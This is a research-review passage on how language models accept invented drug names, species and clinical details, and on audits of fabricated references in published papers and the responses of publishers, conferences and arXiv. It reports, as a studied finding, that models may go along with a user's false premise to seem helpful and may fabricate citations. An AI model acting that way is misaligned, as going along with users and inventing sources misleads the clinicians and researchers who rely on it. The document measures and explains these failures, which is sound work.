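A name doesn't always need a drug-like ending for a model to mistake it for a drug. Henry, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Drug or Pokémon?*, tested whether models could recognise fabricated medications. Mo and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models have mistaken the names of Pokémon, characters from a Japanese video game series, for real drugs in medication lists. Mo and colleagues don't give a rate, so this shows that the error happens but not how often.

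Most Pokémon names don't have a standard drug ending, so the list itself probably suggested that each name was a drug. Unlike "dimicillin", these names are also common on the web, so a check that searches a large text collection would wrongly pass them as real drugs. A lookup in a drug vocabulary should flag them.

### Invented microbes

Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, tested far more models. They gave 57 models, released between 2023 and 2025, the names of 200 bacterial species that don't exist. There were 50 names of each of four types:

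- Two English words, such as "Amber Field"
- Two invented Latin-style words, such as "Solispira lumina"
- A real genus with an invented species name, such as "Mycobacterium ferrum"
- An invented genus with a real species name, such as "Temporibacter coli"

The models were told to rate their knowledge of each species as limited, moderate or extensive, or to answer "NA" if the species wasn't real or they had no information about it. Any rating except "NA" counted as a failure.

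Of 11,399 answers, 7,526 (66.0%) were "NA", 3,835 (33.6%) were failures, and 38 gave no usable result. GPT-5-nano failed on 0.5% of the names, GPT-5 on 2.5%, Grok 4 on 4% and Llama 3.2 3B on 92%. Larger and newer models generally did better, although GPT-4o had a moderate failure rate despite its size.

Some of these failures are mild. An answer of "limited" knowledge for "Mycobacterium ferrum" may be based on the real genus, and it contains no invented facts about the species. The test scores it the same as an answer of "extensive" knowledge for "Amber Field". The 33.6% is an average over the models selected for the test, many of them small or old, so it isn't an estimate for the models that biologists use now.

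GPT-5-nano's excellent score may partly reflect a general tendency to answer "NA". When Münch and colleagues asked 22 models about 3,884 real species, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4 answered "NA" about twice as often as the others. A biologist who used "NA" answers to find invented species would therefore wrongly flag more real species with these two models.

### Why the rates differ

| Test | Model's task | Told it could reject the name? | Acceptance rate |
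|---|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues, six models | Respond to a clinical case with a false detail | Only in the version with a warning | 50–82% without the warning, 44% on average with it |
| Omar and colleagues, GPT-5 | Respond to a clinical case with a false detail | Only in the version with a warning | 65% without the warning, 8% with it |
| Mo and colleagues, three small models | Judge whether a fake drug works for a condition | No | 36–71% |
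| Münch and colleagues, 57 models | Rate its own knowledge of a species | Yes | 0.5–92%, 33.6% overall |

Permission to abstain explains much of the difference for GPT-5. It accepted 65% of the false clinical details by default and 8% with a warning. It accepted 2.5% of the invented species when it could answer "NA". The names and questions differed between the two tests, so permission may not be the whole reason.

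Telling a model that it can answer "NA" does little if the model can't recognise an invented name. Münch and colleagues tried three versions of their prompt on Llama 3 8B. The model failed on 98% of the names with the shortest version, which lacked the explicit instruction to answer "NA" for unreal species, and on 97.5% with a somewhat longer version that included it. The longest version, which also defined each level of knowledge in detail, lowered the rate to 74%. Larger models such as GPT-4 failed on no more than 1.5% of the names with any version.

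Presupposition, which Jung and Gonen used to partly explain the PhantomBench results, probably matters here too. The microbiology prompt left open whether a species existed, but asking whether dimicillin treats an infection assumes that the drug exists. In the clinical cases, the false detail is one finding among many real ones, so challenging it means departing from the task. *When helpfulness backfires* found that models don't reliably resist illogical medical requests even when they know enough to spot the flaw. A model may therefore accept a false premise to be helpful, and its acceptance rate can make it seem less knowledgeable than it is.

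How prominently the question presents the invented thing may matter less. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which contained something invented, such as a non-existent type of brace. Errors that could affect treatment, such as describing a protocol that doesn't exist, appeared in 24.8% of answers when the invention was a detail in a realistic question and in 29.0% when it was the subject of the question. The two sets of questions used different inventions, so the comparison is rough.

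The drug names provide the best evidence on plausibility because the fake drugs and nonsense words differed only in their endings. The results support the weaker evidence from PhantomBench that models are more likely to accept plausible names.

Newer models did better in the microbiology test, but GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on the false clinical details until it received a warning. All four experiments predate the leading models of late 2026, so their rates describe older systems, though their lessons about test design should stay useful for longer.

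### Does accepting a name predict inventing one?

Models also invent medical names without any prompting from the user. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, which tested models on China's licensing exam for pharmacists, reports that several made up drug names when they answered obscure or detailed questions, but it gives no rate. In *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification*, GPT-4o had to list the features of 27 patients from images, using terms from a standard vocabulary. Of the 117 terms it produced, 40 (34.2%) weren't in the vocabulary. Some of these may have been ordinary descriptions in non-standard wording, so the true fabrication rate could be lower.

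A model that accepts invented names may also be more likely to produce them, because if it can't tell an invented drug from a real one, it has no good way to reject its own inventions. The "-cillin" ending that makes it accept "dimicillin" could also help it write a similar name itself. But a model can also accept a planted name because it is going along with the user, which plays no part when the model supplies the name.

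The orthodontics study measured both how models responded to planted names and the citations they supplied, and its results offer some support for a link between the two. On questions with an invented element, Claude Opus 4.5 expressed doubt most often, in 42.2% of its answers, and Llama 3.3 70B did so least often, in 8.9%. Opus also had the smallest share of citations that a search of PubMed and Crossref couldn't find, at 15.8%, and Llama had the largest, at 48.9%. Excluding citations whose lookup failed for technical reasons raises these shares to about 21% and 69%, which are still the smallest and largest.

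Two unrelated rankings of five models would have a one in 20 chance of matching in both first and last place, so this is weak evidence. Some of the citations also came from answers about invented things, where a model that accepted the premise might have needed to invent a source. Allaf and Ozcan say their design can't show whether models would invent treatments unprompted. Under their scoring rules, an answer could count as a "fabricated protocol" only if the question already contained an invention.

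Grok 4 is a counterexample, because it failed on only 4% of the invented microbes but fabricated 50% of its citations on intensive care for brain conditions in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*. DeepSeek-V3 fabricated 8% of its citations and GPT-5.3 fabricated 27%. Grok could answer "NA" about the microbes, while a request for citations encourages a model to supply some. Microbes and citations are also very different kinds of name. The result doesn't rule out a link between accepting invented names and fabricating citations, but it shows that a model with a low acceptance rate in one test can still fabricate often in another.

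A proper test would measure the acceptance rate and the fabrication rate for the same models and the same type of name, such as drugs. With enough models, the correlation between the two rates would show how well one predicts the other. No published study appears to have done this.

For now, it makes sense to measure whichever errors the intended use makes possible. If a model answers treatment questions from memory, the fabrication rate matters most. If it summarises notes or transcripts, which may contain misheard or misspelt drug names, the acceptance rate matters as well.

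## Counting invented references in published papers

Authors may notice invented references and remove them, so asking models for references doesn't show how many fakes reach readers. Two large audits released in May 2026 therefore examined the reference lists of papers already online. Both found that invented references rose steeply from mid-2024, but one audit's estimate for biomedical papers is about 27 times the other's.

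### The Lancet audit

Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter in The Lancet, used the open-access part of PubMed Central (PMC), a free archive of full-text biomedical papers. Topaz also led the study of 26 models described earlier. The audit covered 2,471,758 papers from 1 January 2023 to 18 February 2026, with 125.6 million references. A reference counted as invented only if it met all of these conditions:

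1. It had a PMID. This left 97.1 million references (77%).
2. Its details didn't match the PubMed or Crossref record for that PMID.
3. An automated search for known patterns didn't attribute the mismatch to an error in reading the reference.
4. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged that the mismatch was more than loose wording. For example, "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID" is a careless version of a real, longer title.
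5. PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar had no such paper. If one of them did, the reference counted as an error and not as an invention.

This process found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. One paper in 2,828 had at least one in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The number of invented references per 10,000 papers rose from about four in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. This rate is higher than the share of affected papers because some papers have several invented references.

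Three reviewers checked 500 entries without seeing the system's verdicts and found a precision of 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged are probably not invented. If these false alarms occur at a steady rate, they make up more than a third of the 2023 count but very little of the late 2025 count, and the true rise would be about 20-fold rather than the reported 12-fold.

The team didn't measure recall, so the true total could be much higher than 4,046.

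Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports criticism of the letter. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, says the letter gives too few details of its methods. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity, calls it "simplistic" because it doesn't separate references that support a paper's conclusions from incidental ones.

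### The audit of four collections

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PMC and three preprint servers: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

They searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references. They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove references that were probably not academic, which left 2.33% unmatched. A second search with cleaner titles reduced this to 1.54%. Finally, they searched Google Scholar. A reference passed if there was a clear match, or if several papers cited a work with the same title.

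Some real references still fail such a search, for example because they cite an obscure journal. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't treat every unmatched reference as invented. The unmatched rate was fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022, so they used it as a baseline and counted only the rise above it. In its simplest form, the estimate is

invented references = N × (u − b)

where N is the number of references, u is the current unmatched rate and b is the baseline.

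Suppose that 0.5% of references were unmatched before language models and 0.8% are now. In a million references, 8,000 would now be unmatched, and about 3,000 of those would be invented. Any one unmatched reference would have a 37.5% chance of being invented, but the method can't identify which ones are. An editor who rejected all 8,000 would be wrong about roughly 5,000 of them.

These are the estimates for August 2025:

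| Collection | Papers examined | Share of references invented | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PMC | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932. It assumes that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year. It also depends heavily on PMC, which contributes almost two thirds of the August total, and the team examined only a 10% sample of PMC papers.

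Zhao and colleagues consider their total a lower bound because their matching tolerates spelling and formatting errors. The matching also misses any reference that combines a real title with invented authors.

### Why the two audits disagree about PMC

The PMC sample has 19.2 million references in 374,807 papers, or about 51 per paper. If 0.27% are invented, 10,000 papers contain

10,000 × 51.3 × 0.0027 ≈ 1,390

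invented references. Topaz and colleagues found 51 per 10,000 papers in late 2025, when the rate should have been higher than in August.

The choice of papers can't explain much of this, since both audits used the same archive and their papers average almost the same number of references.

The requirement for a PMID is a much better explanation. Topaz and colleagues excluded 28.5 million references without one, which they describe as mostly websites, books and other works that PubMed doesn't index. But PubMed doesn't index invented papers either. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article argues that publishers or PMC usually add the PMIDs, because few journals ask authors for them. If publishers or PMC find them by searching PubMed for each reference, most invented references will never get a PMID, and the audit will exclude them at the first step. This account of where PMIDs come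 from is plausible but unconfirmed.

The numbers fit this explanation. There are about 115,000 references without a PMID in 10,000 papers, and they would account for the whole gap if only 1.2% were invented. But if invented references were equally common with and without a PMID, including the excluded references would raise the Lancet figure only from 51 to about 66.

An invented reference can have a real PMID. A faulty search may attach the wrong one, or a model may make up a number that happens to belong to another paper, since nearly all numbers in the current PMID range are assigned. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a third route. In July 2026, PNAS retracted a commentary whose authors had given Microsoft's Copilot a list of PMIDs to format as references. Most of the commentary's published references don't appear in public databases.

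The later filters could also have removed invented references. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, may have misclassified some invented titles as loosely worded real ones. But if inventions were equally common with and without a PMID, the filters would have to miss about 95% of them to explain the gap. That seems unlikely, but ruling it out would require measuring the filters' recall.

The larger estimate may also be too high, because subtracting a baseline removes only errors that stay constant. If authors now cite more new preprints or obscure sources that the databases lack, the unmatched rate will rise even if no references are invented. Errors in reading references can also inflate a count, as they did in the first version of İlter's audit, which reported that 17% of citations couldn't be resolved. Such errors should be less of a problem with PMC, which supplies its references in a structured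 format.

Two independent checks that didn't require a PMID both came closer to the larger estimate. İlter's corrected rate of 0.14% is about a third of the rate Zhao and colleagues found on arXiv, but roughly ten times the share Topaz and colleagues found among references with PMIDs in late 2025. The comparison is rough because the fields differ and 11 of the 13 fabricated references İlter found came from two papers.

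Naddaf and Quill (2026) ran the other check for a Nature feature, *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*. They and Grounded AI, a company that makes reference-checking software, examined more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. The software ranked the publications by risk, and the journalists checked the top 100 by hand. Of these, 65 contained at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist, 22 had references to real works, and 13 were unclear.

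That is about 160 affected publications per 10,000, compared with 22 in the Lancet audit for 2025. It is a minimum, because the software rated a few hundred other publications as having some risk of invented references. Zhao and colleagues report that the share of papers with an invented reference rose by at least two percentage points, or 200 per 10,000, in every collection. Measured per paper, the hand-checked figure is much closer to theirs than to the Lancet audit's.

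The PMID requirement therefore probably explains most of the gap. Hand-checking a random sample of PMC references without PMIDs would test this directly. If the requirement explains the whole gap, about 60 references in a sample of 5,000 should be invented. No published study appears to have run this check.

### Other possible causes of the rise

Neither audit can show that a language model wrote a particular reference. Some non-existent references predate chatbots. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traces one to papers dated 2019 and 2021. Google Scholar creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented work can appear in its search results and spread further. But such errors can't account for much of the rise. Even if language models produced none of the invented references that Topaz and colleagues found in 2023, the same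 rate of error would explain only about 8% of those in late 2025.

Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality papers, are another possible cause. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), Topaz and colleagues found 11 papers from 2025 that shared two core authors and appeared in a single surgical journal. The papers contained 15 invented references on subjects as varied as gene editing and gut bacteria. Topaz also told Retraction Watch that invented references are disproportionately common in large open-access journals, where paper mills tend to be active.

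However, those 15 references are only 0.4% of the total, and 91% of the affected papers had just one or two. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in PMC, where the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.018 points. This suggests that most invented references appear in otherwise ordinary reference lists. It doesn't rule out paper mills, which may also use language models and produce papers with only a few fakes.

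Topaz and colleagues also mention changes in journal indexing. If PMC added many journals that check references poorly, the overall rate would rise even if no journal got worse. They don't estimate the size of this effect. It can't be the main cause of the wider trend, though, because the rate also rose on three preprint servers, which PMC's choice of journals doesn't affect.

There is better evidence that language models are the main cause. Zhao and colleagues estimated how much authors in each arXiv subfield used models for writing, and found more invented references where use was higher (a correlation of 0.44). Individual papers with higher estimated use also had more invented references. Last authors on papers with invented references had published 27% to 73% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on similar papers, depending on the collection. Less experienced authors may be more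 likely to use a model and less likely to notice a fake reference.

When the invented references named real researchers, those researchers also tended to be prominent, with 58% more citations than the researchers named in comparable real references. Models similarly tend to cite well-known work when they cite real papers.

The timing is harder to explain. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the steepest rise began in mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues point to the 100 to 200 days between submission and publication, which accounts for only part of the delay. The rise was also late on arXiv, where papers appear without a journal's review. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later arrival of AI search and research assistants explains the delay, but they don't test this.

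### How many get through review

ArXiv's moderators screen submissions before they appear but don't routinely check references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were invented, more than four times the rate in accepted ones. But accepted papers far outnumber rejected ones, so 78.8% of all invented references submitted to arXiv still appeared on the site.

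Journals also leave most invented references in place. Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references, checked their published versions in PMC, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Some of the unmatched references were probably real works, which journals had no reason to remove. If the estimate includes them, it overstates how often invented references remain.

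Grounded AI's software finds about ten times as many suspicious references in submitted manuscripts as in published papers, which suggests that publishers stop most of them. This seems to contradict the preprint study, but both findings can be true if publishers reject many of the worst manuscripts and rarely correct the reference lists of those they accept. The preprint study followed only manuscripts that a journal had accepted.

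Prestigious venues also publish papers with invented references. Among PMC journals, only the lowest tenth by scientific impact has a notably higher rate, and only the highest tenth has a notably lower one. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) checked accepted papers at four computer science conferences. In 2025, about one in 20 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two references that were probably invented. The paper's definition includes real papers cited with a substantially wrong author list, so some of these references are misattributed rather than invented. Cost is a poor reason not to check, since one scan cost about four cents per paper.

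Corrections after publication are rare. When Topaz and colleagues did their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works. *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (Retraction Watch, 2026) describes a pharmacy journal that credited one of its founders with a non-existent Nature article and had left the reference unchanged for a year.

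### What publishers, conferences and arXiv do now

Most large publishers now check references in submitted manuscripts, but they respond differently to fakes. Naddaf and Quill report that Springer Nature withdraws the submission, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions. IOP Publishing uses Grounded AI's software on all the journals it owns. Frontiers' own tool flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, some of them false alarms. PLOS told Retraction Watch in May that it was still exploring options for checking references across its journals.

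Researchers disagree about whether to retract every published paper that contains an invented reference. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of medical journals, argue for doing so in a commentary on the Lancet audit. Topaz favours a correction if one or two such references are incidental to the findings. In November 2026, Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial by a journal's own editors, who couldn't explain its fake references, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026).

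Computer science conferences are stricter:

- ICLR 2026 rejected submissions with hallucinated references. The detection company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 for people to check.
- ACL 2026 found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 papers that it had already accepted. After experts had confirmed each case, it rejected the papers. The ACL statement adds that the authors must go through the normal process to resubmit them.
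- EMNLP 2026 has every reference in every submission checked by software, and senior reviewers examine those it flags. According to GPTZero, which supplies the software, one unverifiable reference can lead to rejection and bar all the authors from submitting in 2026 and 2027.
- NeurIPS 2026 makes authors responsible for verifying their citations, as the NeurIPS guidelines for one of its tracks explain.

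In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as references to non-existent papers. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv uses a detection program and accepts complaints from readers. All co-authors who agreed to be listed normally share responsibility. After the ban, arXiv may accept only peer-reviewed work from an author, typically until the third such paper. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) support the ban but doubt that arXiv can enforce it at scale.

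The audits can't show whether these measures work, because Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025 and Topaz and colleagues' data end in February 2026. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) for 28 November ran under a headline suggesting that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past", but no audit of this size covers the months since February.

The number of papers to check is still growing. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each author only two submissions a month, and rejected papers count towards the limit. 闻 (2026) puts September's submissions at 40,363, about twice as many as two years earlier. In October, arXiv received 42,000 new papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).
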